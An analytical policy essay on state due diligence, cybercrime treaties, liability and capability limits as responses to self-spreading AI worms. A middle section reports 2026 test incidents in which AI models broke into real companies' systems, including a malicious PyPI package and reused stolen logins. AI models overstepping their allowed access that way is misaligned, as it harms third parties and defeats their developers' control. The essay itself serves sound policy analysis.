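A ban on release and a containment rule would both bind governments, but the criminals and terrorists who worry Fei most would not sign either one. International law applies to these groups mainly through the states they operate from. Under the principle of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps against activity on its territory that seriously harms other states, so it can be held responsible for a worm it neither built nor released.

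### From sea mines to malware

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, which never established who had laid the mines. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The Court said that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts against the rights of other states.

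In the Corfu Channel case, Britain had to prove that Albania knew about the mines in its waters. The International Court of Justice did not infer knowledge from Albania's control of the waters alone, but it accepted indirect evidence, including the close watch Albania kept on the strait. Few governments watch private computers that closely, so knowledge of a worm is usually harder to prove.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the principle to cyberspace in two rules. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its government's control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Under Rule 7, it must take all feasible measures to end such operations.

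Norm 13(c), one of the eleven voluntary United Nations norms of 2015, is a weaker version of this duty. Under it, governments should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit "internationally wrongful acts" by digital means. Read literally, this barely covers criminals, because in general only states can commit such acts. CCDCOE's guide *Due diligence* follows the Tallinn Manual in applying the duty to private operations too if their consequences are serious enough.

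### Knowledge, harm and feasible measures

Most governments that accept the duty think it begins when a state knows, or should have known, about an operation. New Zealand would require actual knowledge. Norway says a state is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known, easily detected malware than for missing something new and sophisticated. An AI worm could fit either description, because it may break in through familiar flaws but look different on each machine.

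The harm must also be serious. Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions, while the Netherlands and the Czech Republic say the harm need not be physical. A worm that spreads across household devices without noticeably disrupting them may therefore trigger no duty until it causes serious harm, by which time it is much harder to stop.

The operation must also affect a right of another state, and governments have been reluctant to say which cyber operations do. After NotPetya, no government named a rule that Russia had broken. Costa Rica has been more specific than most, and lists ransomware as an act that is contrary to a state's sovereign rights, whoever commits it.

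A state that meets these conditions must try to stop the operation but doesn't have to succeed. How much it must do depends on its means. Canada would not expect a state with limited technical capabilities to respond to something it had failed to detect, but would expect it to respond once it knew. Austria thinks a state must at least inform the injured state. Italy thinks a state should share information but has no general obligation to do so. This disagreement matters for worms because a sample of the worm and a list of infected addresses may be the most useful things a state can provide.

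### Which governments think the duty is binding

| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| Binding in cyberspace | African Union (a common position), Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Not established as a binding rule | Israel, United Kingdom, United States |
| Undecided or asking for more clarity | Canada, New Zealand, Singapore |

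CCDCOE also counts Australia among the supporters of a binding duty, although Australia's statement says only that a state "should" take reasonable steps. Britain cites similar language to argue that the duty is not yet law, since states have repeatedly called it a non-binding norm.

China's 2021 statement is harder to classify. It says no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory to be used for activities that undermine "national security or interests". The word "shall" sounds mandatory, but the statement sets no threshold of serious harm, so a government could use it to complain about a foreign news site.

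The United States says it has not found the state practice needed to make due diligence a general obligation. It also says that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address" it. The United States and China therefore disagree about the law, but they might agree on what to do about a worm after one has warned the other.

### A worm in three states

Suppose a criminal group in State A releases an AI worm. The worm runs its model on captured graphics processors in State B and uses infected household devices in State C to find and attack more machines. The number of infected machines starts at one and doubles every three days. On day 30, when it has infected about 1,000 machines, the worm encrypts hospital files in State D. Investigators there trace the attack and notify the other three governments.

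| State | When its duty begins | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | On D's warning, or earlier if it knew or should have known | Find the group, seize its servers, and pass on any kill switch or signing key |
| B | When it learns which machines run the model | Have them disconnected and preserve their records |
| C | When it learns that its networks carry the attack | Have Internet providers block the traffic and warn owners, as far as it can |

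D does not need to prove that any government was involved. In nearly the same example, the Netherlands says that if someone attacks it through servers in another country, it may ask that country to shut them down, whether or not a state is behind the attack. Japan and Norway see this as a main advantage of due diligence, since it is so hard to attribute an attack to a state. But D still has to trace the worm to a territory, and to A's in particular if it wants the group arrested.

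In this example, B can do the most to stop the worm, even though the criminals have never been there, because copies elsewhere cannot plan new attacks without the processors it captured in B. If the worm had also captured processors in ten other countries, B's action would achieve much less.

By day 60, if nobody has stopped it, the worm has about a million copies and no state hosts the source. Each infected country, including D, now has a duty to deal with the copies on its own territory. The worm is widely known by then, so a government can hardly claim not to know about the outbreak, although it may not know which machines are infected.

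At this stage, one country can achieve little alone. If C hosts 2% of the copies and removes them all, the worm replaces them in about two hours. But if every other country removes its copies and C removes none, C's 2% could restore the original total in about 17 days, provided the cleaned machines are still vulnerable. If C is doing everything it can afford, it has broken no rule. Other countries would then have a strong interest in paying for the clean-up, and the African Union's position stresses this kind of assistance.

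If A ignored the warning on day 30, it is in breach of its duty. Switzerland says an injured state may then take countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps, short of force, to make A comply) and that A may owe reparations. A would answer that arresting the group would not have stopped the worm, which Fei thinks is often likely. The International Court of Justice considered a similar argument in its 2007 ruling on Serbia's failure to prevent genocide in Bosnia. It held that a state can breach a duty to prevent even if its efforts would have failed, but it refused compensation because nobody had shown that action by Serbia would have succeeded. On that approach, A would be in breach but might owe no compensation for the hospitals.

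### Does the duty include prevention?

The best time to act is before the release, which a duty that begins on day 30 does not cover. Governments disagree about whether the duty begins earlier. Norway sees no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations, and CCDCOE likewise reads due diligence as containing no duty of prevention. Ireland thinks a state must act if it knows of an identifiable risk that people on its territory intend a harmful operation. Under Ireland's view, A would be in breach if its police had an informant in the group and it waited. ELAC (2022), a research institute at Oxford, describes a "patchwork" of obligations to prevent, halt and redress cyber harm, which is compatible with both views.

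Criminal law is the least controversial kind of prevention. Costa Rica lists cybercrime legislation and a national emergency response team among its examples of diligent behaviour. Without a law against releasing malware, a state's police might have no power to arrest anyone who does it.

Securing devices would do more, because worms spread more slowly when fewer machines are vulnerable. Britain has banned universal default passwords on new consumer devices since 2024. But no government whose position is in CCDCOE's collection says that international law requires such a ban, and a duty to regulate devices such as television boxes would go far beyond a duty to take reasonable steps to end a particular attack. Nearly all the positions that discuss monitoring also reject a duty to watch every network, partly on human rights grounds.

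Israel objects to extending the duty of prevention from environmental law to cyberspace. It argues that governments license and inspect power plants, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This objection is good for household devices but much weaker for AI laboratories, which, like power plants, are few, large and known to the authorities.

### The testing accidents of 2026

A laboratory could also release a worm by accident. In 2026 several AI models, none of them worms, entered real organisations' systems during security tests. These incidents show how due diligence would apply to an accidental release.

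Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents covering seven test runs. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

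Each run involved a single instance of Claude, which never copied itself to another machine. The package ran on 15 computers because they downloaded it, and Claude carried out the next break-in itself.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, twice with login details it had found in a public repository and once by guessing passwords. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that, according to Google, Gemini stopped each time it identified the companies as real. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta's Muse Spark exploited a flaw in another company's systems. Neither account describes a model copying itself. Anthropic, Google and Meta had all used the same testing contractor, Irregular, so a single government inspection of its network settings might have prevented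 most of these incidents.

The government responsible for a laboratory would probably not have breached a duty limited to response, because it did not know about the incidents, and neither did the companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of its first three incidents to April, but the company did not find them until July 24. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed them. It found the fourth incident, from January, only in August. With delays that long, the worm in the three-state example could have done most of its spreading before any state had a duty to respond.

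Ireland's version of the duty to prevent harm would not clearly cover the laboratories' accidents, because it concerns people who intend a harmful operation and the laboratories intended none. Costa Rica also recognises a duty to prevent significant harm across borders even from lawful activities, which would cover them. Austria's standard of care rises as technology and known risks change. A government could fairly call the first accidents unforeseen, but it would have trouble saying the same of another in 2027.

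The necessary precautions are ordinary. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the Internet as intended. Relying on the models to avoid harmful actions would be riskier. In a simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. Other countries could ask for much the same under a preventive reading of due diligence.

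Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 Internet access when the model took unauthorised actions there. The institute is part of the British government, so its conduct counts as Britain's own without any need to show a failure of due diligence. This does not settle whether the actions broke any rule of international law.

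It may not take much to get from these accidents to a worm. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that personal AI agents linked by e-mail and shared documents would supply "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

To meet its duty, State A would need a law that lets it arrest the group, and D would need a way to get evidence from A and B. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is meant to provide both. It requires its members to outlaw intentional hacking and interference with data, and it provides for extradition and the sharing of electronic evidence. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) point out in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the convention's wording is technologically neutral, so it can cover crimes committed with AI.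 States should therefore not need a new offence to prosecute someone who releases an AI worm on purpose, but the existing offences generally would not cover a laboratory accident.

The UN Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force. It has 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). China and Russia have signed it, but the United States has not. The older Budapest Convention had 82 parties in June 2026, including the United States but not China or Russia, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). So no global cybercrime treaty in force binds the United States and either China or Russia.

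Reservations could weaken the UN convention against cybercrime. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* records that Azerbaijan will treat interference with data as a crime only if it causes serious harm. A worm may do trivial harm to each of a million machines, and a court that considered each machine separately might find no crime.

Some governments already want to add to the Convention. China has proposed a protocol that would make some service providers liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services, and Russia's draft includes the criminal use of AI. Both drafts also go well beyond hacking, with China's covering false information spread with AI and Russia's covering extremism. The European Union and Britain want proof that the Convention has a gap before adding to it. For worms, it is more urgent that more states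 ratify the Convention.

### Hotlines

Criminal cases take months, which is too slow when State B needs to disconnect its machines the same day. A hotline can carry the warning, a sample of the worm and the addresses involved. The call also has a legal effect, because the other government can no longer say that it did not know. Under the American position, notifying a state creates the expectation that it will act.

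The planned channel between the United States and China may not cover a call about a worm. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement as referring to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one as referring to "AI incidents". The channel was still under development in November, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) says it is for serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence models. But criminals could build a worm around a small open-weight model that someone in a third country had modified. The two governments should agree beforehand that the channel covers such a worm, because an official who is unsure may wait for permission to call. Wu reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which might be a better route if one side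 suspected the other's army.

### Should a state pay even if it took care?

Under strict liability, a state would pay for the damage whether or not it had been careless. A 1972 convention on space law set a precedent by making a state that launches a satellite liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

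Strict liability would make State A responsible for the damage regardless of what it knew, and would give governments a reason to prevent worms even if no treaty listed every precaution. It would also help victims, who otherwise bear the losses from accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

Governments show little sign of wanting a rule that makes a state pay for a worm's damage even if it did its best to stop the worm. Italy and the Czech Republic say explicitly that a state is not responsible if it did its best and failed. The rule would also be harsh on countries whose only connection with a worm was that a criminal had launched it there, perhaps from a hacked computer. A poor country could never pay for the damage from another NotPetya, and attackers might launch a worm from an enemy's territory to make that enemy pay.

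Strict liability might also discourage warnings. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a military worm escapes and will do $1 billion in damage if its owner warns everyone, or $3 billion if the owner keeps quiet. If investigators have a 30% chance of tracing the worm, the owner can expect to pay $0.9 billion if it keeps quiet, less than the $1 billion it would pay after a warning. Halving the liability of owners who warn promptly would cut that $1 billion to $0.5 billion and make warning the cheaper choice. Any liability rule for worms would need some such discount.

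A narrower rule seems more defensible. It would make a state strictly liable only for worms that escape from its own stores or from laboratories it licenses, because it has the same kind of control over these as over a satellite launch. For worms launched by criminals, the state would still owe only the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

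## A ban on spreading compared with limits on AI capability

A ban on releasing worms and a state's duty to stop them both have little effect until somebody has built a worm. A limit on AI capability would act earlier, by keeping hacking skill out of AI models or keeping skilled models away from most people. The fifth premise of the argument for a ban is that such limits are harder to define, cost more and make cheating easier to hide. How true this is depends on the kind of limit.

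### Kinds of capability limit

One kind of capability limit is a threshold tied to a test of hacking skill. If a model passes the test, its developer must add safeguards, restrict access or stop. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about one such threshold, the level at which AI lets many moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for systemic risks. California and New York require leading developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks.

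A test can easily underestimate a model. Earlier evaluations had rated models small enough to run on one GPU as too weak for serious hacking or self-replication. Guan and colleagues think these models reason well enough but lack detailed knowledge. A small model might work out that a website's database is open to attack, then fail because it can't produce the exact command. The software around their worm's model supplied such details. A model could therefore score below a threshold on its own and exceed it once somebody wrote better software for it, and by then its parameters might be public.

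A second kind of limit restricts who can use a model. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software, and later released Fable, a version with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. The American export controls of June 2026 went further, but according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic restored global access two weeks later, after the government relaxed them. Governments can evidently impose and lift this kind of limit quickly. But one government made both decisions, and customers elsewhere had no say.

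Governments can also control publication of a model's parameters, or weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still help, though only at the right chokepoints. Restricting publication also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. A ban on releasing worms raises much less doubt of this kind, since an American jury convicted Morris of releasing one more than thirty years ago.

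The last kind limits the computing power used for training. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against getting around those restrictions by renting chips in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). One country imposes these limits on its rivals, and a limit that countries agreed on would look quite different.

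### A draft agreement to cap training

The fullest draft of an agreed limit on AI capability is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely. The paper mentions cyberattacks only as one of several other dangers that a halt would reduce.

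Their agreement measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations:

- Below 10²² operations, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model at all.

The upper threshold is low by current standards. Two well-known open-weight models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as much computation to train, respectively. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

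To enforce the caps, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a plausible 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The chip rule would therefore stop a hidden group from crossing the upper threshold quickly, but not from carrying out smaller runs without the required approval.

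The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no other way to make the cap last.

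The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council. If a country broke the rules, or stayed outside the coalition and tried to build superintelligence, the members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a deal. They list its drawbacks, including the loss of beneficial AI, the end of the American lead and the risk that inspections would leak secrets.

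Even if governments adopted it immediately, the agreement would do little about AI worms that run on today's models. A worm needs one graphics processor, far below the limit of 16. An attacker could also retrain an existing model for hacking while staying well below the thresholds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text, so retraining a model with 27 billion parameters on a billion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a sixtieth of the amount that needs approval.

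Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because governments would then need more invasive measures to control how people use it. It is probably too late to do this for worms, because Guan and colleagues used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, and no later agreement can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### The two approaches on the same questions

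| Question | Ban on releasing worms | Limits on AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| What does it forbid? | Releasing software that spreads without consent | Training, publishing or widely offering models above a set level |
| What useful work does it stop? | Very little | Some searching for software flaws; under a training cap, much AI research |
| What can outsiders check? | A captured copy | Chips and large training runs; hacking skill only if they can test the model |
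| When can they check it? | After release | Before harm, if nobody has published the model |
| Whom does it bind? | Governments, and criminals through national law | Developers and chip owners |
| What happens after a breach? | Clean-up, accusation, perhaps sanctions | Governments can stop a training run but cannot recall published weights |

A ban on spreading would clearly interfere less with useful work than limits on capability would. Under the ban, a security researcher could still use the most capable model to find flaws, write exploits and test them, because none of this requires the model to spread itself. Limits on capability could prevent a considerable amount of this work. In two weeks with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws. Of these, 14 were serious, equal to about a fifth of the serious flaws Mozilla had fixed in the previous year.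 Mythos later found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

A limit on models that can write exploits would have allowed Opus 4.6, which produced working exploits for the Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, and caught Mythos, which did so 181 times on the same task. For a short time, such a limit looked like a way to separate finding flaws from exploiting them. But defenders also write exploits, to show that a flaw is real and that a patch works, and limiting a whole model would take away its help with finding flaws too. Safeguards like Fable's are designed to block dangerous requests and allow the rest. They draw a finer line than any limit on training could, but they work only while the developer controls access.

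The premise is weaker in its claim about checking, that a state can violate a capability limit without leaving a trace outside the building. This is true of retraining an existing model and of keeping a skilled model secret, but less true of large training runs, which need specialised chips from a small number of manufacturers. On the same assumption about chip speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy about 770 H100s for a month, and those chips would cost about $24 million at the 2025 price. A state could easily afford them and fit them in an ordinary-looking building, so inspectors would have to know where the chips went after leaving the factory. That would be hard, but a government that managed it could find a violation before anyone was harmed, which is impossible under a ban on release.

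Evidence that a ban has been broken may also come late if the worm spreads quietly. Dubber and Lazar cite four breaches, including one at the American telecoms company AT&T in 2024, in which hundreds of gigabytes crossed victims' networks without being detected promptly. A worm that copied a large model to only a few well-chosen machines might be no easier to spot.

States would give up far more under a general limit on AI capability than under a ban on worms. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that countries are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify their power. On that view, a state that accepted a training cap would lose a source of every kind of power, while a worm ban would take away only one weapon. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks a deal to slow AI down is possible,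 but only if it doesn't leave China permanently in second place and Washington is ready to threaten trade restrictions to get it. Nobody has suggested that a ban on worms would need that much pressure, though the US Army's interest in ECHOTRIBBLE suggests that states would still be giving up something they want.

The best argument for capability limits applies only to future models. Most attempts by Guan and colleagues' worm failed, often because its model wrote faulty code. Suppose a better model doubled the success rate, so the number of infected machines doubled every day and a half instead of every three days. After 30 days the worm would be on about a million machines instead of about a thousand. Keeping that model's weights private would deny criminals much of the improvement. They could still get some of it by writing better software around an old model, but nobody has measured how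 much.

### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

In their pilot survey, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to compare three ways of releasing a model that had crossed the elite-exploit threshold. The developer could publish the weights with no safeguards. It could keep the weights private and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Or it could start with those safeguards, give a few defenders an unrestricted version, and publish the weights after four months. The defenders would be Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of researchers paid for finding flaws.

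The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% if the model were published without safeguards, 3.5 times the figure without such a model. The median superforecaster said 15%, three times the figure without one. The median respondent in each group favoured both of the other policies over publishing without safeguards, but individual answers varied widely, and some respondents expected little effect. Only around twenty people answered, and they did so before Mythos existed, so the result is weak evidence for the direction of the effect and hardly any evidence for its size.

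Respondents thought safeguards would mostly stop less skilled hackers. Skilled ones might trick the model into answering, or steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Access through a company's servers would help staff notice suspicious use, but staff would struggle to tell an attacker from a legitimate researcher. Stopping less skilled hackers would still help, since they are numerous and, as some respondents noted, more likely to cause enormous damage by accident.

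Many doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders, who have a lot of software to protect. Halstead and Righetti cite figures elsewhere that suggest it depends on the product, so a head start could work well for Windows but do almost nothing for television boxes. Owners of Windows 10 computers installed about 90% of patches within a week. In an older study of various programs, reaching 90% took between 129 and 799 days, which is more than four months even for the quickest, not counting the time needed to find the flaw and write the patch.

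A published patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw. In one test, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Defenders would therefore need to install the patches, not just write them, before the weights became public. Some respondents objected that eventual publication would cancel the benefit of early access. The objection seems too strong for flaws that defenders have already fixed, but it is fair for flaws in software that people write later.

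### Criminals, individuals and leaked exploits

Perhaps the most serious objection to a ban is that it binds governments, while the people most likely to release a worm are individuals and criminals. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, lone hackers as a class were far more willing to release one than the strongest states. A lack of skill has kept these hackers from doing so since about 2005, but AI could remove that barrier.

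Supporters can reply that states supply exploits for other people's worms, as the National Security Agency unwittingly did when its exploits leaked in 2017. The agency had used the main one, EternalBlue, for at least five years. Halstead and Righetti put the market price of an elite exploit on the order of $10 million, but the leak made EternalBlue available for free.

This reply is weaker than it seems. The agency lost exploits, not a worm, and had used EternalBlue for surveillance and counterterrorism, which a ban on self-propagation would allow. Such a ban would therefore not have prevented the leak. Rules on how long agencies may keep flaws secret, and how they store exploits, would have been more relevant. The leak also mostly helped North Korea and Russia, and a ban would have stopped both from releasing their worms if they had signed it and complied.

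The reply is stronger for a complete AI worm. Guan and colleagues withheld the details of the software around their model because they would help attackers, and a military programme would produce much better software of this kind. Dubber and Lazar warn that someone could reconstruct a leaked agent from its model weights alone. A ban on release would remove one way for this technology to reach criminals, since every released worm leaves copies on its victims' machines. A ban on development would do more to keep it from them, because a ban on release would not stop a thief from stealing a stored worm or a careless contractor from leaking one.

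Capability limits restrict criminals more directly than a ban on spreading does, because someone who cannot get a skilled model cannot build a worm around it. How much this matters depends on who would do the damage. If governments accounted for 30% of the expected harm from worms, a ban that every government obeyed would directly prevent 30% of the harm, while a release policy that halved the risk from everyone else would prevent 35%. If governments accounted for 60%, the same two policies would prevent 60% and 20%. Both shares are invented for illustration, and Halstead and Righetti, their experts and their superforecasters disagree substantially about which attackers would cause most of the damage.

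### Defences that need no agreement

Dubber and Lazar recommend voluntary restraint rather than a ban or a cap. To keep military cyber agents from spreading to others, they advise governments not to leak rivals' hacking tools for political effect and not to give such agents to proxy groups, even when doing so would make it easier to deny involvement. They also ask researchers to consider the risks before publishing weights or training code for models that can hack from start to finish, and sometimes to share them only with trusted partners. This last request is a voluntary limit on capability, so their position is closer to that of people who favor capability limits than it first appears.

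For defence, they recommend systems that look for unusual behaviour instead of the signatures of known malware, and tools that watch for replication across cloud providers and the Internet's main links. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, make similar recommendations to the European Union and add that Europe should depend less on American models. European users had a practical reason to agree after they suddenly lost Fable in June 2026.

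The plan also includes fallbacks for when those defences fail. Water and power companies would divide their networks into separate segments and keep controls that staff can work by hand. Critical records would also exist on paper. These measures would work regardless of who released the worm or which model it used, and nobody would have to define or attribute anything first. Dubber and Lazar concede that most of this is old advice, which operators have neglected because of the cost or because they trusted their outer defences. Operators may continue to neglect it even when warned of a new danger.

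Their case against a ban is less convincing when the ban covers only release. Their point about verification is a good objection to inspecting stored weapons, but investigators who capture a released worm do not need its owner to reveal anything. They also give no example of a ban that made defenders complacent. Criminals would remain a threat under any treaty, so a hospital should still have enough reason to keep its backups.

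### Using both

A ban on spreading can coexist with a capability limit, since the ban governs what people do with software and the limit governs which models they can get. The Global Call for AI Red Lines already aims at both, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, which describes limits on what AI systems may do and on what humans may do with them. But putting both into one treaty would be a mistake if it delayed the easier agreement until the harder one was reached, as once happened when the ban on biological weapons was tied to a ban on chemical weapons.

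A limit that keeps the most capable models from criminals and terrorists probably has the best chance of early agreement. Fei notes that at the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would establish a protocol of best practices for this purpose. Unlike a training cap, such a limit would not require either government to give up any capability of its own. It is weakest against open-weight models, which several Chinese companies publish and anyone can run. The two governments could start with a narrow rule that developers test these models, before publishing the weights, with attack software at least as good as Guan and colleagues'. If a model did well in the test, its developer would have to give defenders time to install patches before publishing it. China might see even this rule as an attempt to slow its companies down, and American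 developers who publish weights might also object to being slowed.
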